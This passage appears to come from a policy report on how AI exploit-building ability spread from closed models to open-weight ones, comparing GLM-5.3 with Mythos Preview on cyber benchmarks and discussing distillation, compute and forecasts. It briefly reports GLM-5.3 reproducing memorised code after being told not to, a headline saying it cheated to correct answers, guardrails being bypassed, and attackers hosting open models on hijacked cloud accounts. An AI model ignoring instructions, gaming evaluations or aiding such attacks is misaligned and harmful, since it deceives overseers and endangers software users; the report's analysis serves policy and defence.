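| ExploitBench | 24.4% | 32.2% | 54.4% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym, two hours | 29 | 36 | 105 | 181 | 216 |
| ExploitGym, six hours | 39 | 70 | 130 | 247 | 293 |

On CyberGym, GLM-5.3 is level with the best closed models in the table. On ExploitGym, it solved more than three times as many tasks in two hours as GLM-5.2, but only about half as many as the two closed models. Even its developer's results therefore put GLM-5.3 well behind the best closed models of August at exploitation. This conclusion does not cover Mythos Preview, a model from April.

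Two governments then tested the model. CAISI published its assessment on 17 September and called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that CAISI estimates the lag at around four months, which goes back to about when Mythos Preview was announced.

Japan's AI Safety Institute took longer to reach a similar view. On 2 October it reported that the ability to build advanced exploits had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent. It had tested GLM-5.2, although GLM-5.3 had been available for more than a month by then. The institute repeated the test with GLM-5.3 and published the results on 30 October. According to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), a Japanese news report, GLM-5.3 averaged 0.61 out of 16 on ExploitBench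 in the first attempt, compared with 2.80 for GLM-5.2.

The testers looked through the logs and found that GLM-5.3 had never submitted anything to the grading tool in 32 of the 41 tasks. They changed three settings in the harness, all to do with how it handled the model's reasoning from one step to the next. They then ran both GLM models again:

| Japanese institute, ExploitBench | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GLM-5.3 |
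|---|---|---|---|
| Average score out of 16 | 3.37 | 5.22 | 8.34 |
| Flaws taken to one of the top three tiers | 5 of 41 | 19 of 41 | 31 of 41 |
| Flaws taken to the top tier | 0 of 41 | 1 of 41 | 8 of 41 |

GLM-5.3 reached full code execution on seven of its eight top-tier flaws. The institute couldn't determine which of the three settings had caused the difference.

A tester who stopped after the first attempt would have ranked GLM-5.3 below its predecessor. So a low score for an open model is much weaker evidence of inability than a high score is of ability, and the institute warned that a failure under one set of conditions doesn't show that a model lacks the ability. Kimi K3's score of zero on ExploitBench looks more reliable, because Anthropic also recorded no successes when it tested that model later.

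Testing the model on the 41 flaws cost an estimated $679, or about $97 for each case of full code execution. That is cheap, but the exploits worked only on V8 on its own, without the rest of the browser's defences. The flaws were also public, so the model may have seen analyses or even finished exploits for some of them in training.

### Anthropic's tests

On 29 September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models similar to Mythos Preview had "now arrived" in attackers' hands. In their tests on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built a full exploit in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview.

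Anthropic also tested models on its own private benchmark, where success means taking full control of what a program does next. GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4% of 100 randomly chosen tasks, and GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on none. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* reports 6% for Mythos Preview and 0% for Kimi K3 and the smaller DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

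In a session with Anthropic's researchers, GLM-5.3 found several flaws in a real browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into one exploit. A web page carrying that exploit could read any file on a visitor's computer. The flaws were previously unknown, so the model can't have memorised an exploit for them. However, this was a single session, chosen because it was the best, so it doesn't show how often such attempts fail.

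Anthropic ran another trial with GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version of the model. The researchers gave it public information about a recently disclosed Chrome flaw and a second known flaw, and it built an exploit that used both. This took 20 minutes of a person's attention, eight hours of work by the model and $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. The people at risk are users who are slow to update.

### Whole attacks and memorised code

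GLM-5.3 looks weaker at carrying an attack through. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, gave it 13 scenarios based on real incidents, each of which required it to choose a route, complete interdependent steps and recover from failures. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that it completed three of the 13 at least once and refused none of them. That was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model.

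Closed models have done far better in Irregular's tests. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios, and Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* also mentions a score of twelve out of twelve. The scenarios weren't identical, so these numbers don't give an exact ratio, but only a very large difference in difficulty could explain the whole gap.

Irregular also noted that GLM-5.3's results followed a progression it had seen in closed models, starting with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. If GLM-5.3 is still near the beginning of that progression, its lag on whole attacks could be as long as eight months, twice CAISI's overall estimate. AISI likewise found that GLM-5.2 was further behind on the network range than on narrow tasks.

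A separate test by Irregular raises doubts about scores for finding flaws. The testers planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Code the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs. This remembered code sometimes gave the model an early clue and sometimes only confirmed what it had already found.

A model that remembers the original code can compare it with the altered version and spot the change. An attacker looking for a flaw that has been in the code for 17 years has no clean original to compare it with, so the test probably overstates how well the model would find such flaws. Cutting off internet access doesn't prevent this comparison, because the code is already in the weights.

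In other tests, GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory even though Irregular had explicitly told it not to. Irregular has seen closed models rely on memorised code too. Memorisation is therefore a reason to distrust all models' absolute scores, but only a weak reason to think that GLM-5.3 is further behind than it looks.

### Is GLM-5.3 comparable to Mythos Preview?

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and wants people to believe that withholding Mythos Preview was sensible and that free Chinese models are dangerous. Its finding supports both beliefs. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic was also considering a stock market listing at the time. But a company that sells access to models doesn't obviously gain by announcing that a free one is nearly as good.

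The Japanese institute saw full code execution on 7 of 41 flaws (17%) with one attempt each, which is higher than Anthropic's rate of 12% for GLM-5.3. So there is no sign that Anthropic exaggerated what GLM-5.3 can do.

Mythos Preview's 14% success rate is harder to interpret. It equals about six of the 41 flaws per pass, but in the benchmark's main published setting, Mythos Preview had achieved full code execution on 18. Counting a flaw as exploited if any of several runs succeeded would explain some of the gap. A smaller budget or a stricter definition of success in Anthropic's September test could explain the rest. A setup that lowers both models' scores may also make the models look closer in ability than they are.

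Chance is another reason for caution. In 410 attempts each, GLM-5.3 succeeded 50 times and Mythos Preview 56 times. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about three percentage points in GLM-5.3's favour to six in Mythos Preview's. Four successes in 100 against six is no evidence of a difference, though it isn't good evidence of equality either.

The available comparisons are below. Only the two rows from Anthropic's September tests put both models through the same test in the same setup.

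| Measure | GLM-5.3 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 84.5% (Z.ai) | 83% (Anthropic) |
| ExploitBench, average score | 52% (Japanese institute), 54% (Z.ai), 61% (CAISI) | 57% (CAISI), 60% (benchmark's creators) |
| ExploitBench, full exploits per attempt (Anthropic, September) | 12% | 14% |
| Anthropic's private exploit benchmark (September) | 4% | 6% |
| ExploitGym, two hours | 12% (Z.ai) | 17% (Anthropic) |

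CAISI's 61% for GLM-5.3 counts the best of three tries at each flaw, while the Japanese institute allowed only one, so it may not mean that GLM-5.3 is ahead of Mythos Preview, which scored 60%. Mythos Preview got that score, which gentic.news gives as 9.55 out of 16, without human help. With occasional hints from a person, it scored 9.90 and reached the top tier on 21 of the 41 flaws. GLM-5.3 reached the top tier on eight in the Japanese institute's test. Some of that difference must come from the hints and the number of tries, but it suggests that the models are closer in average score than in how often they reach the top tier, the last and most dangerous stage.

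On this evidence, it is fair to call GLM-5.3 "comparable" at building exploits if that means it can do the same kind of thing less often. Judging by the ExploitGym figures, it succeeds about two-thirds as often, and an attacker can make up the difference by trying more times. gentic.news puts the cost of Mythos Preview's ExploitBench run at $36,428, more than 50 times what the Japanese institute paid for its pass with GLM-5.3, although the two totals may not cover the same number of attempts.

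The word fits less well for whole attacks, where GLM-5.3's best result is three of 13 scenarios. It also applies only to the April version of Mythos Preview. AISI later tested a newer version that finished "The Last Ones" twice as often as the original, and by August publicly sold models were scoring over 75% on ExploitBench.

### Who can run it, and what has come since

GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters. At one byte each, the weights take up about 750 gigabytes, far too much for a personal computer. Even so, the download page showed about 410,000 downloads in a month, along with 37 compressed versions made to run on less hardware. The Japanese institute also mentions reports of attackers installing open-weight models on cloud accounts they had broken into, which lets them avoid paying for the machines.

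GLM-5.3 still held the open-weight record at the end of October, both in Irregular's tests and on Epoch AI's Cyber index. Neither evaluation covers Mistral's Large 4, and both came before Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November and Amazon published Ergo in December. Kimi K3.1 Pro is the most likely of the three to have beaten that record, because it is the strongest of the recent open models in general ability.

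General ability is a poor guide to exploit ability, however. In Z.ai's comparison, Kimi K3 was about level with GLM-5.3 on two coding benchmarks, scoring 88.3% to GLM-5.3's 88.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 67.5% to its 66.9% on DeepSWE. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored 32.2% and GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%. A model can therefore write ordinary software as well as GLM-5.3 and still be far worse at exploits, so Kimi K3.1 Pro's general scores don't show whether it matches GLM-5.3 at exploits. GLM-5.3's results are best read as a minimum for what anyone could download by December 2026.

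## Why capabilities spread to open models, and what could slow them

Z.ai has far less computing power than Anthropic, yet in August 2026 it released a model that can build the kind of exploits Anthropic had kept from the public in April. One reason is that training a model to a given level gets cheaper every year, so smaller developers can follow the leaders. They can also train directly on cyber tasks, learn from closed models' answers and run their models in better harnesses.

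### Cheaper training

The main cost of training is compute, the calculations that go into producing a model. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, break a developer's spending into two steps. Hardware turns dollars into calculations, and algorithms turn calculations into performance:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

The performance a developer gets from an investment depends on how many calculations the money buys and how much performance those calculations produce. Both improve over time, so the same performance costs less. For example, an image classifier that cost over $1,000 to train in 2017 cost about $5 in 2021.

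The same improvements make a given level of performance cheaper, so more developers can reach it, but they also let the biggest spenders get a better model for the same budget and move further ahead. Pilz and colleagues therefore expect dangerous abilities to appear first at the biggest spenders and then spread, while the biggest spenders keep their lead. They lose that lead only on tasks where they have little room left to improve. This may be why GLM-5.3 is level with the best closed models on CyberGym but well behind them on exploits.

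A simple formula relates the lag to compute. Suppose the leader has R times as much compute as the follower, and the compute needed for a fixed level falls by a factor of g each year. After t years the follower needs only 1/g^t of what the leader used, which it can afford once g^t = R. So:

lag in years = log(R) / log(g)

If the follower has a tenth of the compute and g is 10, the lag is 12 months. With the same g, a lag of 5 months would imply a compute ratio of only about 2.6. The real ratio seems much larger. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as Z.ai and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, combined. So either g is greater than 10 or the followers catch up through other channels too.

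This is only an illustration, because nobody knows g very precisely. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a study of 231 language models in which the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, so g is about 2.7. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6. Anson Ho of Epoch AI, who also tries to account for post-training, has a best guess of 10, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. The highest of these estimates is in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which looks at the models that reached each capability level with the least compute but relies partly on the author's subjective weights.

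| Yearly gain g | Source | Lag with a tenth of the compute | Compute ratio implied by a 5-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 | Study of 231 models | 28 months | 1.5 |
| 10 | Epoch AI | 12 months | 2.6 |
| 60 | MIRI | 7 months | 5.5 |

The formula also assumes that the follower's compute stays constant while it catches up. If that compute grows by a factor of h each year, the lag becomes log(R) / log(g × h). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, and Epoch AI finds that open-weight developers have fallen only somewhat further behind. With R = 10, g = 10 and h = 5, the lag is about 7 months, the top of the range AISI measured in July. Efficiency gains and growing budgets could therefore explain much of the observed lag, but this is fairly weak evidence because g is uncertain.

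Some improvements also help the biggest developers more. Ho describes small-scale experiments in which the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed about 6 times less compute than an older design, and 26 times less in training runs 30 times larger. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms bring no benefit until a developer has enough compute to use them. To the extent that progress works this way, g is smaller for followers and the lag is longer.

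### Copying methods

Developers behind the frontier benefit from a better method only if they learn about it. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that shared progress made training 7.5 times more efficient over the period it studied, but that some developers needed up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same ability. This suggests that some developers have valuable methods that others lack.

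One laboratory's lead often doesn't last long. SemiAnalysis describes a repeating cycle in which one laboratory jumps ahead and the others work out what it did. By its count, open models took 8.5 months to match the first reasoning model and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which it treats as the start of the era of AI agents. SemiAnalysis sees the catch-up time halving with each era, but that trend covers only three eras, and SemiAnalysis chose the models that define them.

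DeepSeek-R1 shows how much a copied idea can matter. Epoch AI's rough estimates suggest that R1 used a tenth of the training compute of OpenAI's o1, and Raschka put its release-day lag at 130 days. The formula gives that lag only if g is about 640. SemiAnalysis measured the lag to a later version of R1 and got 8.5 months, which would still require a g of about 26. OpenAI had already shown that training a model to reason at length worked, so DeepSeek could concentrate on reproducing the result.

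Knowing the method doesn't remove the delay entirely. Epoch AI points out that a follower would still need perhaps three months for a new training run, during which the leader keeps improving. MiniMax and Z.ai also spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, so they evidently can't just copy a finished method.

### Further training on the same base

GLM-5.3 came out only 59 days after GLM-5.2. Z.ai avoided most of the usual delay by not starting from scratch. A new model normally begins with pretraining, which produces a base model by teaching it to predict text from a huge collection. In post-training, the developer refines the base model, partly by having it imitate good solutions and partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success.

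Z.ai says on its *GLM-5.3* download page that the model uses the same base as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training". Outsiders can't fully check this, but the two models have the same number of parameters. If the claim is correct, post-training alone more than tripled the number of ExploitGym tasks solved in two hours.

Building exploits suits reinforcement learning because a program can check whether an attack worked, and old flaws with known fixes provide plenty of practice tasks. Z.ai calls this ability in its model "emergent" and says it developed faster than expected. But Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai specifically trained the model to find vulnerabilities by having it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. Both accounts could be true if Z.ai trained for the skill and got more of it than it had planned.

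It matters whether exploit skill comes from deliberate practice or simply from being good at code. In April, the researcher Nathan Lambert guessed in *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* (Interconnects) that a model could learn most cyber skills by becoming superhuman at coding, which has a lot of public data. Kimi K3 is evidence against a strong version of this view, because it matched GLM-5.3 on two coding benchmarks but did far worse on exploits. Deliberate practice probably explains much of that gap.

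If so, other open models may be closer to GLM-5.3's exploit ability than their current scores suggest. Moonshot could give Kimi K3 similar practice without pretraining a new model. So could anyone else with enough chips and expertise, since its weights are public.

### Distillation

In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many thousands of problems, saves the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Developers everywhere distill their own models, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using outputs to build competing models.

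In September 2026 the US government accused six Chinese companies of distilling US AI models on an industrial scale. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies say these companies extracted billions of tokens, partly through resellers that hide where requests come from, and that distillation is the core of their strategy. They also say that Moonshot used Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, and that Z.ai had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by mid-2026.

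China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless the next day. In *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, Chen and Li (2026) report that the ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if the US acted against Chinese developers. According to ITPro's *What is AI distillation?*, the ministry also said the US had "extensively distilled Chinese models". Chen and Li complain that the agencies provided no evidence.

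There is good evidence that distillation takes place. In February, Anthropic reported over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which it attributed to three Chinese companies. In November, Reuters reported that the practice had spread from academic research into industry, based on its review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents (carried by The Straits Times as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*).

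Sources disagree about how much of China's progress distillation explains. A US official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

The amounts of data were large but differed greatly between companies. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* breaks down Anthropic's figures: about 150,000 exchanges for DeepSeek, 3.4 million for Moonshot and 13 million for MiniMax. Lambert considers DeepSeek's share negligible. He estimates that Moonshot and MiniMax together collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, which could noticeably improve post-training. For comparison, Olmo 3, an open model he worked on, used about 20 billion tokens of such data.

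Epoch AI roughly estimates that distillation cuts the compute needed by a factor of several, but probably less than ten. In the formula, a threefold cut would lower an effective compute ratio of 10 to 3.3 and, with g = 10, shorten the lag from 12 months to about 6. However, the evidence comes from a few models and benchmarks, and some estimates of g may already include the benefits of distillation.

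CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) argues that Chinese companies wouldn't put so much effort into distillation if it weren't worthwhile. This is a reasonable argument that distillation helps, but it doesn't show how much. CNAS says a direct test would require training the same model twice, with and without the distilled data, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Outsiders also lack the necessary data and base models.

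Release timing and the way models are trained both give reasons to doubt that distillation explains the newest models' exploit skills. SemiAnalysis' dates imply that Fable 5 came out in early June, about five weeks before Kimi K3 launched. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert argues that Fable 5 therefore probably had no effect on Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2, which conflicts with the agencies' account. He also thinks that distilled answers mostly help to start training in a new area, and that most of the later improvement comes from reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning needs the model's own attempts, which another model's answers can't replace.

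The other reason is that closed models' guardrails limit what others can copy from them. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* notes that Anthropic's classifiers block advanced attack requests, so Claude's answers would contain few good examples of exploits. A model trained on those answers could become strong at coding but remain weak at exploits, as Kimi K3 did. GLM-5.3 then improved rapidly at exploits through practice. Distillation may still have improved the base it started from. Axios reported in June that the software company Graphistry suspected GLM-5.2 was distilled from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

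Distillation could spread cyber capability even if it only helps developers catch up with leading models, and even some opponents of the method seem to think it can do that. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that the founder of ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, banned its AI division from distilling outside models. One reported reason was that distillation can close the gap with competitors but makes it hard to overtake them.

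### Better harnesses

Someone can also get more out of a weak model without changing its weights. A post by the company noze, also titled *GLM-5.3*, gives an example from CyberGym. GPT-4.1, an older model, solved 3.45% of the tasks when it got the least information about each flaw and 17.12% when it got the most, using the same harness both times. A harness that collects published fixes, software versions and earlier test results could help an attacker in much the same way.

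Sometimes fixing problems in the harness is enough to raise a model's score. When the Japanese institute changed three settings, GLM-5.3's ExploitBench score rose more than tenfold. A competent attacker would make similar fixes.

Open models can also run in harnesses built by closed developers. Z.ai tested GLM-5.3 on CyberGym, ExploitGym and ExploitBench inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness. *I Tried Kimi K3 Inside Claude Code* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 was usable in an existing Claude Code setup, although the author still preferred Claude Opus for difficult decisions. Keeping a model private therefore doesn't stop people from running open models with good tools. Lambert suspected in April that Mythos Preview may have depended on better, unpublished tools, but there is little public evidence either way.

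An open model can become more capable after its release, because people can keep improving the harness, the software around it. Better harnesses don't necessarily shorten the lag between closed and open models, though, because closed models benefit from them too.

### The supply of chips

A shortage of training chips can delay the development of a model, while withholding the weights delays only their release. The developer and selected customers can still use the model, and someone could steal it.

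US export controls keep the most advanced chips from Chinese companies, and on 16 November the US government said it would tighten the controls further. American spending on compute is growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, growing about fourfold a year. Ho thinks the capability gap between the US and China is unlikely to narrow much over the next two or three years.

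A wider compute gap would lengthen the lag, but only slowly, because in the formula the lag grows with the logarithm of the compute ratio. With g = 10, doubling the ratio adds 3.6 months, or only about 2 months if the follower's own compute also grows fivefold each year. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that if efficiency keeps improving, a small, unmonitored cluster might eventually be enough to train a dangerous model, and controls on compute would then stop working.

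Chinese companies can also evade the chip controls. According to CFR, a US foreign-policy think tank, the White House says that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on banned American chips in Thailand. Companies can also smuggle chips or rent them through cloud services. Anthropic argues that tighter controls and action against distillation would preserve the American lead. It has a commercial interest in both, although the arithmetic supports its view that compute matters.

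Export controls don't affect every open-weight developer. Amazon has plenty of chips, for example, and still chose to publish Ergo's weights.

### The cost of running large models

The hardware needed to run a model limits who can use it, but doesn't delay when it is built or released. In April, Lambert guessed that Mythos Preview had about 8 trillion parameters and that running such a model would take roughly 100 H100s, a common type of AI chip, at about $10,000 a day. He concluded that such a model would give the best attackers stronger tools without giving them to every teenager.

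GLM-5.3 has made that protection much weaker. It is less than a tenth of the size Lambert guessed for Mythos Preview. Its weights take up roughly 750 gigabytes, which would fit on about ten H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each, though running the model requires some extra memory. At Lambert's price per chip, ten H100s would cost around $1,000 a day. Many criminal groups could afford this, especially for a few days' work on a valuable target.

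Smaller versions reduce the cost further. The cloud company Vultr lists GLM-5.3-Flash at 320 billion parameters, with only 18 billion used for each token, and says it performs better than GLM-5.2. In Anthropic's trial, GLM-5.3-Flash built a Chrome exploit for about $20. GLM-5.2 can also run on a machine with about 25 gigabytes of memory by reading most of its weights from disk as needed. noze notes that this is slow, so it would suit a patient attacker better than one trying to exploit a new flaw before people install the fix.

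Kimi K3, which launched in July (Axios, *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results*, 2026), is harder to run because it has 2.8 trillion parameters. If future open models need to be this large to reach new cyber abilities, the cost will exclude more attackers for a while. But GLM-5.3 is much smaller than Kimi K3 and much better at exploits, which is a reason to doubt that they will need to be this large.

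### Why developers publish weights, or stop

Publishing weights helps a company win users who might otherwise choose a better-known competitor. Brookings, a US think tank, describes open weights as part of Chinese companies' strategy for gaining adoption at home and abroad. Outside developers may also improve the model. Z.ai says it released GLM-5.3 partly because defenders need open tools too.

On the other hand, anyone can host a published model and compete with its developer on price, and the developer can't stop misuse. These drawbacks grow as models become more expensive to train and more dangerous, so a company that publishes today may stop next year.

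Companies have moved both towards and away from open releases. According to Epoch AI, Mark Zuckerberg argued for open models in a July 2024 essay, but Meta later reportedly planned to keep its next generation closed, then said it would eventually offer open versions. Alibaba has moved towards closed releases. Baidu, which had been committed to closed models, published the weights of ERNIE 4.5 after DeepSeek's success with R1.

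If one company stops releasing its weights, how far open models lag the frontier depends on the next-best developer that still releases them. On Raschka's measure of general ability in December, Amazon's Ergo was 84 days further behind the frontier than Kimi K3.1 Pro. So if every Chinese developer had kept its weights private, the lag on that measure would have grown by at most 84 days. The difference could be larger for exploits, where Ergo's results are unknown.

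Z.ai tried a much shorter delay with GLM-5.3, holding back the weights for two weeks after launch while it tested and strengthened safeguards and gave selected security partners access. Two weeks gives defenders little time, and Z.ai acknowledged that it couldn't control how people modified or used the model once the weights were released.

### Government limits

The US government has shown that it can restrict releases quickly. Fortune (2026) reports that the government temporarily imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable after Amazon researchers got past Fable's guardrails. It also initially told OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to selected partners. But these were closed models from American companies, which could still withdraw them.

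The White House has not settled its position on open-weight models. In July, Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reported that the administration defended open-weight models while accusing Moonshot of copying Claude. The Treasury secretary threatened sanctions over large-scale distillation that amounts to theft. By mid-August, according to Axios, the administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models as well.

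Sanctions or better defences against distillation could delay the next model by making it harder to train. A US ban on hosting Chinese weights would only make them harder to get. Hugging Face, the American site where Z.ai publishes its models, would have to remove them, but Chinese sites such as ModelScope could keep hosting them. Law-abiding companies would lose access, while criminals could keep their existing copies or download new ones abroad.

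China could do more to slow the spread, because its companies make the strongest open-weight models. So far its policy has mostly encouraged wider use. A package from eight government agencies in January supports training, adapting and distilling models for industry, and cities including Shanghai and Shenzhen promote techniques that reduce the need for compute. The government might change this policy if open models caused serious damage in China. Even then, a ban on publishing weights would keep only future models from the public, and Chinese developers and the Chinese state would still have them.

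## Forecasting the next arrivals

Forecasting an arrival requires a capability level, a starting date and an estimate of how fast open models will reach that level. Forecasters have added a measured lag to a closed model's release date, extrapolated open models' scores, extrapolated the trend in the lag, or relied on judgement. These methods can be checked against the case of Claude Mythos Preview, because GLM-5.3, an open model that builds exploits at a comparable rate, arrived between 14 and 28 August 2026.

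### Adding a lag to a release date

The simplest method is an addition:

arrival date = date of the closed model + lag

Forecasts of when an open-weight model would match Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April, depend on which measured lag is added to that date. The Decoder reported that Lyptus Research measured a lag of 5.7 months for cyber, which gives about 28 September. Epoch AI's 2026 average of four months for general ability gives about 7 August. GLM-5.3 arrived between those dates, closer to 7 August. AISI's internal 2025 measurement of 6 to 10 months would have given October at the earliest.

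This method assumes that the next lag will be like the previous ones. In July, AISI warned that its newer range of 4 to 7 months is "not predictive" of whether open models will repeat the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. That worry was reasonable, because Epoch AI had put Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of the trend on its cyber index. If open models had kept following the old trend, they would have needed the usual lag plus those 7 months, or 11 to 14 months, and would have matched Mythos Preview between March and June 2027.

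GLM-5.3 came more than six months before that, so open models did repeat the jump in exploit building. This is only one case, and the evidence is much weaker for carrying an attack through a network.

The size of a jump also depends on the measure. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* uses Anthropic's chart of general ability to estimate by eye that the score rose about 8 points in the two months between Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, a gain that had previously taken roughly six months. That puts Mythos Preview about four months ahead of schedule in general ability, compared with seven in cyber.

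### Extending scores to a threshold

Another method is to fit a curve to open models' scores and extend it until it reaches the closed model's score. Citizen Hacker's *How long until Mythos-level capability is generally available?*, from a website that tracks this question, uses three of Mythos Preview's scores as thresholds: 94.5% on GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), 77.8% on SWE-bench Pro (software engineering), and 83.1% on CyberGym.

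For each test, the site takes the best score up to each date and fits a logistic curve, which flattens near a maximum. It then repeats the fit on 1,000 random resamples of the data. The probability for that test is the share of these fits that cross the threshold by 31 December 2026. Multiplying the three probabilities gave an 85% chance of full parity by that date.

There are several reasons to be sceptical of that number:

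- Each curve rests on only five or six points.
- The site fits its curves to "non-restricted" models, which by Citizen Hacker's own definitions include closed models on general sale. The 85% is therefore closer to the chance that anyone could *buy* such a model than the chance that anyone could download one.
- Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the three tests are independent, but one better model would raise all three scores. If each test had a 90% chance, multiplication would give 73%, while the true figure could be as high as 90%. This error makes the forecast too low.
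- The best open model was 6.1 points behind on GPQA Diamond and gaining about 2 points a quarter. At that rate it would catch up in January 2027, which is hard to square with an 85% chance by December.

Open models passed the CyberGym threshold quickly. Their best score rose from 68.7% in April to 84.5% with GLM-5.3 in August. But CyberGym only requires a model to crash a program, so these scores are little help in predicting when open models will be able to build exploits.

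ExploitBench would have been a better test, but it would also have misled a forecaster in July. GLM-5.2 had scored 24.4%, and Kimi K3, launched 30 days later, had scored 32.2%. A straight line through those two points reaches Mythos Preview's 57% in mid-October, but GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% in mid-August, after one more round of training on the same base model as GLM-5.2.

The rate of progress in cyber has been unstable for closed models too. According to Help Net Security, AISI's estimate of the doubling time for cyber task length fell from 8 months to 4.7 months within three months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 also beat the newer trend, and AISI couldn't tell whether they were one-off exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

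### Extending the trend in the lag

Citizen Hacker also tracks "time to parity" on SWE-bench Verified, an older software-engineering test. This is the number of days between the first closed model passing a given score and the first open model passing it. It fell from about 440 days for a score of 49% to about 106 days for a score of 80%, a fourfold drop over roughly two years.

Adding 106 days to the Mythos Preview announcement gives 22 July, three to five weeks too early. That is close for such a simple rule, but it may be partly luck. The test measures coding, not hacking, and its users stopped using it in February 2026 because models had probably seen the answers in training.

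The trend also makes the lag seem to shrink faster than it does, because a threshold enters the data only once an open model has matched it. If closed models passed a threshold on 1 January, the data on 1 April would either show a lag of 90 days or less or omit the threshold. Recent thresholds that open models are slow to match are therefore missing.

The trend also cannot continue for long. Another fourfold drop would leave a lag of about 26 days, but even GLM-5.3, which reused its predecessor's base model, came out 59 days after that predecessor.

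### The forecasts after Mythos Preview

Experts can take into account things that trend curves leave out, such as a company's plans. Their forecasts are harder to score, though, because they often predict different events. The event might be a rival company building an equally strong closed model, somebody publishing an equally strong model for download, or a published model running on hardware that an ordinary person can afford.

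Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, focused mainly on rival companies in Hyperdimensional's *New Sages Unrivalled*, published in April. He expected two or three American companies to have the ability within about six weeks and China to get it some time later. Press coverage also attributed to Anthropic an estimate that it was 6 to 18 months ahead of its rivals, including OpenAI.

In Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, said defenders had "something like six months" before open-weight models caught up at finding bugs. Nathan Lambert, writing in Interconnects the same week, said it usually takes 6 to 18 months for someone to reproduce a closed laboratory's capability in the open. He also asked whether open models were really staying within 6 to 9 months of closed ones on cyber.

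Three more forecasts followed in June. Anthropic expected "many other AI companies" to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, and noted that those companies could release them without safeguards. David Sacks, the White House's former lead on AI, estimated that the US was 6 to 9 months ahead of China, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*. The cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of English-speaking countries, warned in NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) that "the timeline is not years, it is months".

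| Forecast | Event | Expected date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, April | Two or three US companies have the ability | About late May 2026 | OpenAI close in April, ahead on ExploitBench by July |
| Stamos, April | Open models catch up at finding flaws | Early October 2026 | August, judging by CyberGym |
| Lambert, April | An open model reproduces the ability | Late August 2026 to August 2027 | August, for building exploits |
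| Citizen Hacker, spring | Unrestricted models match three scores | 85% by the end of 2026 | CyberGym threshold passed in August |
| Anthropic, 2 June | Many other companies have such models | December 2026 to June 2027 | OpenAI and Z.ai by August |
| Sacks, June | China reaches the US level | October 2026 to January 2027, for Mythos Preview | August, for building exploits |
| Five Eyes, 22 June | Not clearly stated | "Months" | August, if they meant public availability |

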